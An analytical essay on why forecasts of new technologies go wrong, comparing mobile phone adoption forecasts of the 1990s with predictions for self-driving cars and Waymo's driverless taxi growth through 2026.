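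Early analogue networks had limited capacity. Hausman notes that they were given so little radio spectrum that Los Angeles and New York had severe capacity problems in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Kelly says that growth in Hong Kong also revived when limits on capacity and spectrum eased. Digital systems could carry more calls on the same frequencies. GSM also gave manufacturers one large market, so they could make phones and base stations more cheaply. Germany and Italy had each started with a domestic analogue standard that was unpopular abroad, and Kelly observes that their markets took off only after they switched to international standards.

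New competitors brought prices down. In Japan, customers could buy their own handsets from April 1994, and new operators entered the market in 1995. Subscriptions rose 87 percent that year, to about 8 million. In the Philippines, where five operators competed, subscriptions more than doubled that same year. The number of countries that allowed some competition in mobile services rose from 28 in 1993 to 103 at the start of 2000, according to the ITU. A forecaster in 1991 would have had to predict these government decisions, and Kelly thought this made forecasting harder than it would be in a stable market.

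Even two networks in a market didn't guarantee low prices. The FCC licensed exactly two in each American area, and Sheth and Sisodia cite a 1993 government finding that in at least two-thirds of areas, both networks charged the same or nearly the same prices. More competitors arrived after the FCC auctioned new spectrum in 1995. The average monthly bill fell from $97 in December 1987 to $39 in December 1998, though part of the drop came from new customers who made fewer calls.

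The price of the phone had also been a barrier. In 1984 Colin Leinster warned in Fortune that prices would not fall fast enough to make a car phone as irresistible as it sounded. A phone cost $2,500 at the time (Yuan and Pressman, 2020, *When cell phones were a "hot new industry"*). Ten years later the cheapest portable phones cost less than $100, and many were free with a contract, because network operators paid for the handset and recovered the money from monthly bills. Sheth and Sisodia put the cost of winning one new customer at about $500, or seven months of an average bill, and add that many of these customers brought in little or no profit.

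Prepaid plans removed another barrier. Operators give credit to contract customers, so they turn away people with poor credit records and those too young to sign. Prepaid customers need no credit check or monthly commitment. These plans spread during the 1990s, mostly after the forecasts in Kelly's first table were made.

Mobile phones reached a different group of buyers from the one forecasters had in mind. Early phones were heavy and used a lot of power, so most were fixed in cars, and companies aimed them at drivers and travelling professionals. Many early American forecasts assumed only 1 or 2 percent of people would ever subscribe. Marty Cooper, who worked on Motorola's first portable phones, remembers people laughing when he predicted that more than half of mobile phones would be portable within five years of launch. In 1988 businesses bought 71 percent of the mobile phones sold in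 the United States. By 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered business users, and in 1996 Kelly described teenagers and grandmothers using mobile phones in Hong Kong.

Outside the rich countries, forecasters had even less evidence to work from. China went from 3.6 million subscribers in 1995 to 85 million in 2000, according to the ITU. American subscriptions grew by 26.5 percent a year over the same period, within the 24 to 36 percent that the five forecasters expected for the world. Their growth rates would therefore have been about right for a market that had already had mobile phones for twelve years. But the American share of the world's subscribers fell from 37 percent in 1995 to 15 percent in 2000.

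Some analysts eventually learned from this. Around 1999 the investment bank Lehman Brothers raised its forecast for US mobile phone adoption in 2007 from 50 percent of the population to 70 percent, and expected adoption to reach 50 percent by 2002. Gregson's *Lehman Brothers Revises Wireless Growth Estimates for the Positive* reports that the bank's analysts had expected bills to keep falling, but cheap packages of calling time led people to talk so much more that bills rose. CTIA counted 49 subscriptions per 100 Americans at the end of 2002, almost exactly as predicted. By the end of 2007 there were about 85, so even the raised forecast for 2007 was too low.

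### Do people misjudge compound growth?

Someone might also underestimate a fast-growing market simply because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series that grew by a constant percentage, as numbers or a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. In some tests, two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of the correct value. The faster the series grew, the worse people did. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

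In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found a similar error in people's finances. They used surveys in which Americans estimated the total repayments on a loan and then the interest rate those repayments implied. Nearly everyone underestimated the rate. For example, twelve monthly payments of $100 on a $1,000 loan look like 20 percent interest, but the yearly rate is about 35 percent because the borrower owes less each month. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less.

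Some of the mobile phone forecasts look like this kind of mistake. By Kelly's figures, the world had 55 million subscribers at the end of 1994 and just under 80 million a year later. Adding about 25 million every year after that gives 205 million in 2000, very close to the forecasts from Motorola and BIS. But BIS stated a compound growth rate, so it can't simply have added the same number each year. Professional forecasters can also calculate growth, whereas the people in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments relied on intuition.

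The forecasters went wrong by choosing too low a growth rate. Subscriptions had grown by 48.8 percent a year from 1991 to 1995. Continuing that rate from 80 million would have given a forecast of about 580 million for 2000, which was still too low but much closer than any of the five. Growth had to slow eventually, but the forecasters expected a sharp slowdown too soon. Misjudging compound growth may still have had an indirect effect, since a forecaster who calculates 580 million and finds it absurd may lower the growth rate until the result looks reasonable. Kelly's tables cannot show whether this happened.

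Incentives also favored low forecasts. Kelly thought it understandable to err on the side of caution, and operators with low forecasts easily beat their business plans. Low forecasts did cause problems, including handset shortages and poor planning of networks and spectrum. But a company with too many customers is much better off than one with a network it can't fill.

### Satellite phones and mobile data

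Iridium, a company backed by Motorola, launched 66 satellites so that people could make calls from anywhere on Earth, and opened its service in November 1998. It had hoped for about 500,000 customers by the end of 1999, but had about 20,000 when it filed for bankruptcy that August. ICO, a company with a similar plan, filed two weeks later, according to press reports listed by the ITU.

Iridium failed partly because ordinary mobile phones did so well. Its planners designed the system around 1990, when the world had about 11 million mobile subscribers and coverage was patchy. They expected their customers to be business travellers who would often be out of range of a ground network. By 1998 there were more than 300 million subscribers, and networks covered most of the places those travellers went. GSM phones also worked in many countries. An Iridium phone cost around $3,000, was much bulkier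 and needed a clear view of the sky, so it was of little use indoors. Underestimating how far ground networks would spread would also have made satellites seem more necessary than they were.

A mobile operator with a ground network could start in one city and add transmitters as customers signed up, but Iridium had to put nearly all its satellites in orbit before it could sell continuous worldwide service. It therefore committed about $5 billion before it knew how many people wanted the service.

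Third-generation (3G) networks, which could carry data much faster, also disappointed at first. Operators planned to open them in 2001. According to UMTSWorld, WCDMA, the 3G technology that European operators had chosen, had 0.01 percent of the world's mobile subscribers in September 2002, or about 100,000 people. That December, AT&T Wireless postponed its own launch by six months, to the end of 2004, and cut the number of cities from thirteen to four. Phones were one obstacle. Before the European networks opened, strategy+business explained that manufacturers had about 18 months to build handsets that handled music, video, e-mail and voice over three radio bands.

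Lehman Brothers' forecast of American phone subscriptions for 2007 was too low, but the firm was too optimistic about mobile data. Gregson reported that, around 1999, its analyst Blake Bath expected wireless and the internet to combine within two years and then grow as explosively as the wired internet had. Three years later, AT&T Wireless was still delaying its 3G launch.

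## Self-driving cars up to 2023

Early mobile phones were heavy, expensive and often out of range, but people bought them anyway because a dropped call rarely hurt anyone. A driverless car can kill someone when it fails, so a company can't take the driver out until the car reaches a reliability threshold, a failure rate so low that nobody needs to watch it. A demonstration can't show that a car has reached this threshold, though many forecasters treated demonstrations as if they could.

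### Demonstrations from 1979 to 2015

In the summer of 1979 Rodney Brooks, who later co-founded the robot maker iRobot, helped test a cart at Stanford that found its own way around an indoor obstacle course. Brooks (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I*, recalls that the cart took nine pictures and spent fifteen minutes planning a path before driving each metre blind, so it averaged four metres an hour.

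Eight years later, a van in Bavaria steered itself at 96 km/h, 24,000 times as fast. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the armed forces university in Munich, chose the Autobahn because it is visually simple, with no crossroads, traffic lights or pedestrians, and curves that follow a known formula. According to Dickmanns's *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving* (2015), the regional motorway authority lent the team a new stretch of more than 20 km near Dingolfing, not yet open to the public. *Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, a page on Dickmanns's website, Dyna-Vision, describes the stretch as free of obstacles.

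The van's processors were far too slow to analyse a whole video image in time, so the program used the van's speed and the curve of the road to predict where the edges of the lane would appear next. It examined only small squares of 32 by 32 pixels around those points, then used the gap between the predicted and actual edges to correct its estimate of the van's position. Other groups analysed whole images, which took many seconds or even minutes per image, so their vehicles moved very slowly.

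Dickmanns had also made a good forecast. In the 1970s he expected microprocessors to become ten times as powerful every four to five years, and concluded that within a few decades they would be able to interpret video in real time. Like Moore's trend, this helped predict when a computer could follow a lane, but not how often it would make a mistake in traffic.

Developers also had a choice between changing the car and changing the road. Daimler-Benz had proposed guiding cars with electric cables buried in each lane. Dickmanns argued that cameras could also detect obstacles and use the signs and markings already made for people. The European car industry eventually agreed to a large research programme on computer vision. Brooks thinks developers took this approach too far, and self-driving cars would have come much sooner if cities had added equipment to their roads.

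In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert. DARPA (2014) gives the results of this race and the two that followed:

| Race | Course | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | None of 15 vehicles finished; the best went 7.5 miles |
| Autumn 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five vehicles finished; Stanford's won in 6 hours 53 minutes |
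| 2007 | A staged city with moving traffic | Six of 11 teams finished; Carnegie Mellon's won |

In about 18 months, the best vehicle went from completing 5 percent of a desert course to completing an entire course. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says people began to think of self-driving cars as practical only after the 2007 race, twenty years after Dickmanns's drive.

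Google hired several of the people behind these vehicles and announced its own project in October 2010. Its eight cars had driven more than 1,000 miles on public roads without human intervention and more than 140,000 with only slight help, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010). A backup driver always sat behind the wheel (Associated Press, *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers*, 2010). By the spring of 2014 the cars had driven nearly 700,000 miles, but Google's *The latest chapter for the self-driving car* said the company still had to teach them more streets in Mountain View, its home town, before trying another town.

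In autumn 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) calls it the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads. Waymo's driverless service in Phoenix opened to the public five years later.

### Forecasts and what existed when they fell due

Chris Urmson, who led Google's project and had worked on Carnegie Mellon's DARPA vehicles, made the best-known remark about timing in his March 2015 talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*. He asked how soon the car would come out and answered that "it's hard to say because it's a really complicated problem". He then said that his elder son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen".

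This was a goal, and it came with a warning about the date. BBC News' *TED 2015* (2015) restated it as an aim to make the technology "standard on roads within five years". That September, The Optimist Daily's *Should you hope your child never has to drive a car* (2015) noted that Google had set no timeline for a public launch. The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) reported that, a year after the talk, Urmson told an audience in Austin that the wait might be three years or thirty. He said it was "a bit of both", because it would depend on where people lived.

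Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was much more definite. He said at an investor event in April 2019 that "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis". According to Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, Musk expected the software to have all its features by the end of 2019, people to be able to stop watching the road by the second quarter of 2020, and regulators in some places to start giving approval by the end of 2020.

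Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was less absurd than it sounds, because owners would add their own Teslas to a ride-hailing app, as CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* explains. Tesla built its millionth car in March 2020, so roughly enough cars existed. But the software wasn't reliable enough to drive them without a person watching, and Tesla ended 2020 with no robotaxis.

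Dennin also lists Musk's earlier predictions. In June 2015 Musk expected full self-driving in three years, in December 2015 he expected it in about two years, and in November 2018 he expected it the next year. Between June 2015 and April 2019 his expected date moved from mid-2018 to mid-2020, slipping about six months per year. Someone who assumed in April 2019 that this slippage would continue would have predicted late 2021, which was still too early.

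In 2021 Gizmodo Australia reviewed other companies' promises. The table lists Gizmodo's examples, Musk's promises, and a target that Ford announced in August 2016.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | What existed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Jin of Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | None on sale |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About end of 2017 | Driver assistance |
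| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft trips in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | People drove nearly all Lyft trips |
| Ford, 2016 | Taxis with no steering wheel in commercial service | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on sale | 2020 | On sale in March 2021 |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Level 4 vehicles, at first in limited areas | 2022 | Driverless taxis in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco |
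| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None |

Honda and McKinsey did well because their predictions were narrower. Honda's car could drive itself in some conditions but needed a person ready to take over. McKinsey expected the first Level 4 vehicles to stay within fixed areas and warned that testing might take years because the vehicles would have to encounter so many uncommon situations. The forecasts that failed badly depended on either a car that could drive itself almost anywhere or a very large number of self-driving cars.

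### Who expected it to take longer

Many people who knew the field expected a long wait for self-driving cars, which looks reasonable now. When Google announced its project, John Markoff wrote in the New York Times article *Google Cars Drive Themselves, in Traffic* (2010) that even the most optimistic predictions put deployment more than eight years away. Fortune (2015) reported that most car executives expected a commercial autonomous car to take a decade or more.

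On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, extending as far as 2050, because he thought the hype was leading the public to wrong conclusions (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). After Musk's investor event, he proposed a test in which a car with no safety driver takes paying passengers to destinations they choose, on ordinary streets with human drivers. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks predicted that no Tesla would pass it on 31 December 2020. Kai-Fu Lee, an enthusiastic investor in Chinese AI companies, also doubted that there would be a million robotaxis, and offered to eat them if there were.

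Brooks exaggerated slightly when he added that no experimental deployment anywhere had removed the safety driver, since Google had done so in 2015, though only for Mahan's single ride. In 2019 only about 400 approved people could use Waymo's trial service in Phoenix.

In 2010 the journalist Ryan Avent said that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because self-driving cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, doubted that consumers could get them before the 2030s. They bet $500 on whether the cars would be widely available to people without a driving licence by her 16th birthday, according to National Review.

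Lee gave three main reasons to expect delay. Products that can kill people take a long time to get from the laboratory to public use. When a self-driving car crashes, the victim will sue its maker, and a jury will award more against a rich company than against an ordinary driver, even if the car is safer on average. And regulators get blamed for deaths caused by something they approved, but not for deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented. These are good reasons, but up to 2023 the main cause of delay was the time it took to develop the software. Arizona let companies test with few restrictions, and Waymo still didn't open its service there until 2020.

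Some people with no cars to sell were also optimistic. In 2014, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought self-driving cars would be commonplace by 2020. He later wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that they had been held up by problems such as how a driver and a pedestrian silently agree on who goes first. Some people will step in front of a car that always stops for them.

### Christiano's bets

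The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano kept an unusually complete record of his overly optimistic forecasts. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets because everyone he spoke to disagreed (Christiano, 2023). He put the probability at 60 percent in April 2016, 50 to 60 percent by the middle of 2017, and below 50 percent by 2018.

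He lost because, by his reckoning, only Phoenix clearly qualified, and only from 2022. Readers of his post pointed out that Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, was operating or hiring in up to eight cities. But some of its services had waiting lists, and in San Francisco many customers could use it only at night and in half the city. Even a generous count would have given fewer than ten cities. Some of the bets also required the service to cover more than half of the commutes within a city.

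With a 60 percent chance of winning, a bet at even odds should earn an average of 20 cents for every dollar staked. Christiano bet to take a position rather than to make much money. He thought people were too sure that the limits of the cars in 2016 would still apply seven years later. The bets all depended on nearly the same event, so together they count as little more than one missed forecast.

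Christiano now thinks he should have said 30 to 40 percent, given what he could have known in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He also thinks 10 percent would have been about as unreasonable as 60. The Brier score supports this if the right probability was 35 percent, because both forecasts are then 25 points off and have the same expected penalty. On the actual outcome, though, the penalty is 0.36 for 60 percent and 0.01 for 10 percent.

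The people Christiano had argued with worked in technology, in universities and on self-driving cars. Almost all of them thought 50 percent was too high, and the three who worked on the cars said it seemed crazy. This is one person's memory of conversations, and three people are a small sample. But his account fits the press reports of 2010 and 2015, and he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people were right when he was wrong.

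In 2023, Brooks went back to a chart of forecasts that industry executives had made by March 2017 and found that every one whose date had passed was wrong. These executives knew the technology, but they also had to attract investors and engineers before they had anything to sell. Musk gave his million-robotaxi forecast to investors two days before Tesla's quarterly results were due. A mobile phone operator could gain from a low forecast that it then beat, but a self-driving company that said "about 2035" would have struggled to raise money. Newspapers reported the boldest dates because those made better headlines, and people remember those forecasts.

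Urmson's 2019 forecasts can be quoted as a success or a failure, depending on the interview. According to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, Urmson, who was then running the self-driving company Aurora, expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years and thought it would take 30 to 50 years for them to be everywhere. In another interview that year, which a reader quoted below Brooks's post, he expected tens of thousands within five years. American driverless fleets had roughly a thousand cars in 2023, which is within the range of the first forecast but well below the second.

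### Why the last failures take so long to remove

A self-driving system has to be right far more often than a driver assistance system. In his 2015 talk, Urmson estimated that American drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles. An emergency braking system only needs to act on those rare occasions, and preventing half of the crashes would be a great success. A self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, with nobody there to correct its mistakes. That is around 1,000 decisions a mile, or 100 million over 100,000 miles.

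Google had learned in 2013 that it couldn't rely on a person to catch the mistakes. It lent cars to about 100 employees, gave them two hours of training and told them to keep watching the road. While his car was travelling at 65 miles an hour, one man turned round to get his laptop from a bag on the back seat, then turned round again for a cable to charge his phone. Urmson concluded that the better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver becomes. Google therefore decided to skip driver assistance, which meant that its cars, unlike early chips, would earn nothing until they were good enough to drive alone.

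Most miles are easy, so a system that handles ordinary traffic soon looks competent. The remaining failures come mainly from rare situations, of which there are very many kinds. For example, one of Google's cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles on the road. No engineer would have thought to plan for that situation, but the car slowed down and handled it.

A made-up example shows why progress gets harder. Suppose a car fails in ten kinds of situation that each come up once every 10,000 miles. Together they cause one failure every 1,000 miles. The car also fails in 100 rarer kinds that each come up once every million miles, and in 1,000 kinds that each come up once every 100 million miles.

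| Kinds of situation | Each occurs once every | Together they cause one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
| 100 | 1 million miles | 10,000 miles |
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 100,000 miles |

Engineers who fix the failures in the first ten kinds of situation cut the failure rate by about a factor of ten. To cut it by the same factor again, they have to fix 100 more kinds and drive 100 times as far to meet each one. By March 2016, Google's cars had driven themselves 1.3 million miles in six years, according to SXSW (2016). Over that distance, they would have met each situation in the second row about once and probably missed most of those in the third.

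The problem is less hopeless in practice, because one improvement can fix many kinds of failure. A car programmed to slow down in uncertain situations can handle a wheelchair and a duck without a special rule for either. By 2015, Google was also simulating three million miles of driving a day, more than twice the distance its cars had driven in six years. But a simulator can only test situations that engineers have recorded or thought of.

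If a car's failure rate falls by a constant percentage each year, we can calculate when it will reach the threshold. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles has to cut its failure rate by a factor of 1,000 to reach one failure per million miles. That is about ten halvings, since 2^10 is 1,024, and it would take ten years at one halving a year or twenty years at one every two years.

| | Failures halve every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
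|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per failure at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After two years | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| After five years | 32,000 | 10,100 | 5,700 |
| Time to one failure per million miles | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |

A failure rate that halves every year falls by 50 percent a year, and one that halves every two years falls by 29 percent a year. A company that has watched its cars for only a year or two may not be able to tell these rates apart, especially if it keeps changing the software and the routes. Yet a forecaster in 2010 would have predicted 2020 from the faster rate and 2030 from the slower one. The failure rate that regulators or customers will accept is also uncertain. If they want one failure per ten million miles, reaching it would take another 3.3 halvings, or about three to seven more years.

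Uber was much further away. According to an article that Brooks quotes, it was far from reaching its target of one safety-driver intervention every 13 miles. Getting from 13 miles to a million takes about 16 halvings of the rate. The comparison is rough, because most interventions don't prevent a crash.

Demonstrations are almost useless for measuring how often a self-driving car fails. A car that fails on average once every 1,000 miles would complete a 20-mile test route 98 percent of the time and DARPA's 132-mile desert course about 88 percent of the time. But a fleet of 1,000 of these cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have about 100 failures a day. If the cars failed once per million miles, the fleet would have about one failure every ten days.

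Machines can start work sooner where failures do less harm, because the threshold for using them is lower. Starship's delivery robots, which carry groceries along pavements at low speed, had made about 4 million deliveries by April 2023, according to figures a reader posted below Christiano's article. They had been working without constant human oversight for years.

### How many miles it takes to prove a car is safe

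Even a company whose cars are safe enough has trouble proving it. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. At the time, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

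Suppose that a self-driving car is exactly as dangerous as that, and that deaths happen independently. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn), where λ = 1.09 / 100,000,000

For 95 percent confidence, a clean record has to be so long that a car this dangerous would achieve it only 5 percent of the time. Setting P to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

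Self-driving cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2016, which gave almost no evidence about their death rate, since cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 98.6 percent chance of covering that distance without a death.

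The calculation gives the miles needed to prove that a car is safe, but a car can be safe long before anyone has proved it. Companies can also count events that are more common than deaths, which takes fewer miles. Urmson's rate was one driver mistake leading to a crash every 100,000 miles, so 300,000 miles without such a mistake would be enough to show that a car does better. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix after driving far fewer than 275 million miles. But fewer crashes don't guarantee fewer deaths, because the software might avoid minor collisions and still make a rare, fatal mistake. It is also unclear how much the earlier miles still count after each big software update.

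### Two accidents that changed schedules

The halving calculation assumes smooth progress, but one accident can suddenly stop a programme. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The safety driver was looking at a phone, much like the man in Google's test five years earlier.

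Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Arizona operation. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, Urmson's company. A person crossing a road with a bicycle is an ordinary event, so this failure showed how far behind Uber was and is weaker evidence about the most careful companies. Waymo was already testing cars without safety drivers elsewhere in the Phoenix area and continued to do so.

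In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and, as programmed, the car pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but few engineers would have tested that response with a person under the car.

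California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, including by failing to disclose the dragging at first. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless service across the country. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024. The regulator's response was close to what Timothy Lee had predicted in 2010, though Cruise's dealings with regulators mattered as much as the crash.

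By then many people expected too little of the technology. Three days after the Cruise collision, Readly's *The slow road to self-driving cars* (2023) told readers that if they looked out of the window for a self-driving car, they would be there "an awfully long time". The following January, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said that sceptics had felt vindicated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. The order applied only to Cruise, and Waymo's cars were still carrying passengers there.

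## Driverless taxis since 2023

Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, four months after the Los Angeles Times wrote that sceptics felt vindicated. By March 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). Anyone who concluded from the Cruise accident that driverless taxis would make no further progress was soon wrong too.

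### Waymo's growth

Waymo began giving more than a million rides a month in spring 2025 (Waymo, *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth*, 2025). It gave 15 million that year, about three-quarters of all the rides in its history. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) has figures for February and October 2026. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists car counts for 2025, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) has a newer count.

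| Date | Paid rides per week | US cities | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | | |
| End of 2024 | | 3 | |
| Spring 2025 | about 230,000 | 4 | 1,500 |
| August 2025 | | 5 | about 1,840 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | 6 | |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 | |
| October 2026 | | 15 | about 4,000 |

Waymo started 2026 in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. By March it had added Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, and Nashville followed. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 at the start of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It launched in Las Vegas on 14 September. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) calls Las Vegas the sixteenth metropolitan area, but the cities listed here total 15, which is also Hong's count.

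Waymo's weekly rides rose tenfold in 22 months, doubling about every six and a half months. American mobile phone subscribers also increased nearly tenfold, from 91,600 in January 1985 to 900,000 in the second half of 1987, but doubled more slowly, about every nine or ten months. The comparison is loose, because one person can take five rides a week but usually has one phone subscription. Mobile phones reached 91,600 subscribers 15 months after service opened in Chicago, whereas Waymo took more than three years after its public opening in Phoenix to reach 50,000 rides a week.

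Waymo now starts service in new cities much faster than it did in its first. Google's engineers worked for about ten years before Waymo offered driverless rides to the public in one metropolitan area. In some places Waymo can now go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), though it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. A forecaster who had seen only the first ten years would have had little reason to expect ten new cities in nine months.

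### The target of one million rides a week

Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, told people to expect a million rides a week before 2027, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. In February 2026 she repeated the target for paid rides in the United States. The target was less ambitious than it sounds, because Waymo would have passed a million weekly rides in October if rides had kept doubling every six and a half months.

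California's figures make the target look out of reach. Companies must report their driverless rides to the state's Public Utilities Commission, and *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures for July to September. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record, 50 percent more than a year earlier but only 8 percent above the previous weekly peak, in April. At 50 percent growth a year, rides take more than 20 months to double.

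In spring, California had about two-thirds of Waymo's rides, and all the other states together had roughly 170,000 a week. For Waymo to reach a million rides a week while California stays near 360,000, the other states would need about 640,000, nearly four times as many as in spring.

The number of cars gives a rough national estimate for September. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco metropolitan area and more than 900 in the Los Angeles area, together a little under three-fifths of Waymo's fleet. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo gave somewhat more than 600,000 rides a week across the country. This is consistent with a mid-2026 forecast by the forecasting company FutureSearch, which expected Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, to report about 650,000 with its fourth-quarter results, with a 50%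 chance of a figure between 580,000 and 780,000. Waymo will probably miss its target by about a third, a far smaller error than companies made in 2016, when they promised services that didn't exist by the deadline.

Waymo's other plans need even faster growth. It wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro. In mid-October, reaching the 2026 target meant doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The fleet had taken about 17 months to grow from 1,500 to 4,000, a rate of one doubling per year. Reaching 20,000 on time would require a doubling every six months.

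Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September, 18 percent more than in the previous three months, but rides fell 3 percent. The cars had no passengers for 47.9 percent of those miles, up from 41.1 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing to serve new areas, or that a break in freeway service may have left them in the wrong places. The second explanation is plausible because the commission approved a much larger service area in August, including Sacramento and San Diego.

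Demand for driverless taxis in California may not be near its ceiling, despite the slowdown there. American mobile phone growth also slowed between 1986 and 1991, then recovered partly because prices fell and capacity grew. A driverless taxi company would have to find its own way to cut prices and add capacity.

A lack of money could also slow Waymo down. It raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of Other Bets, a division that lost $2.05 billion from July to September on revenue of $372 million. Other Bets includes other businesses, so the accounts don't show how much of the loss is Waymo's or whether Waymo makes money in the cities where it is established. Unlike the early chip makers, Waymo still depends on money from investors and lenders who expect it to be profitable later.

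### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Brooks reports that the company had disclosed at least seven accidents by October. That month Musk predicted 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, then in November said the fleet would double, which would make it about 60. He had also wanted to open in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's account opened in none of them. In spring 2026 Tesla's service was still only in Austin, where a limited number of cars ran without an employee on board, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

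Amazon's Zoox has a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. At the end of 2025 it was giving free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. In spring 2026 it announced larger service areas in both cities and tests in Austin and Miami. Brooks puts Zoox about two years behind Waymo and thinks that if both companies failed, it would be many years before anyone else in the United States could raise enough money to try again.

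That argument doesn't apply to China. Baidu promised in 2015 to sell driverless cars to consumers by 2020. It runs driverless taxis instead, and reported more than 250,000 rides a week in October 2025. Waymo had reached about that level in spring 2025.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

In September 2026 Waymo compared the crash record of its driverless cars with an estimate for human drivers. The comparison covered 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and included crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury, or 841 fewer, which implies about 185 such crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers.

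| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 82% |

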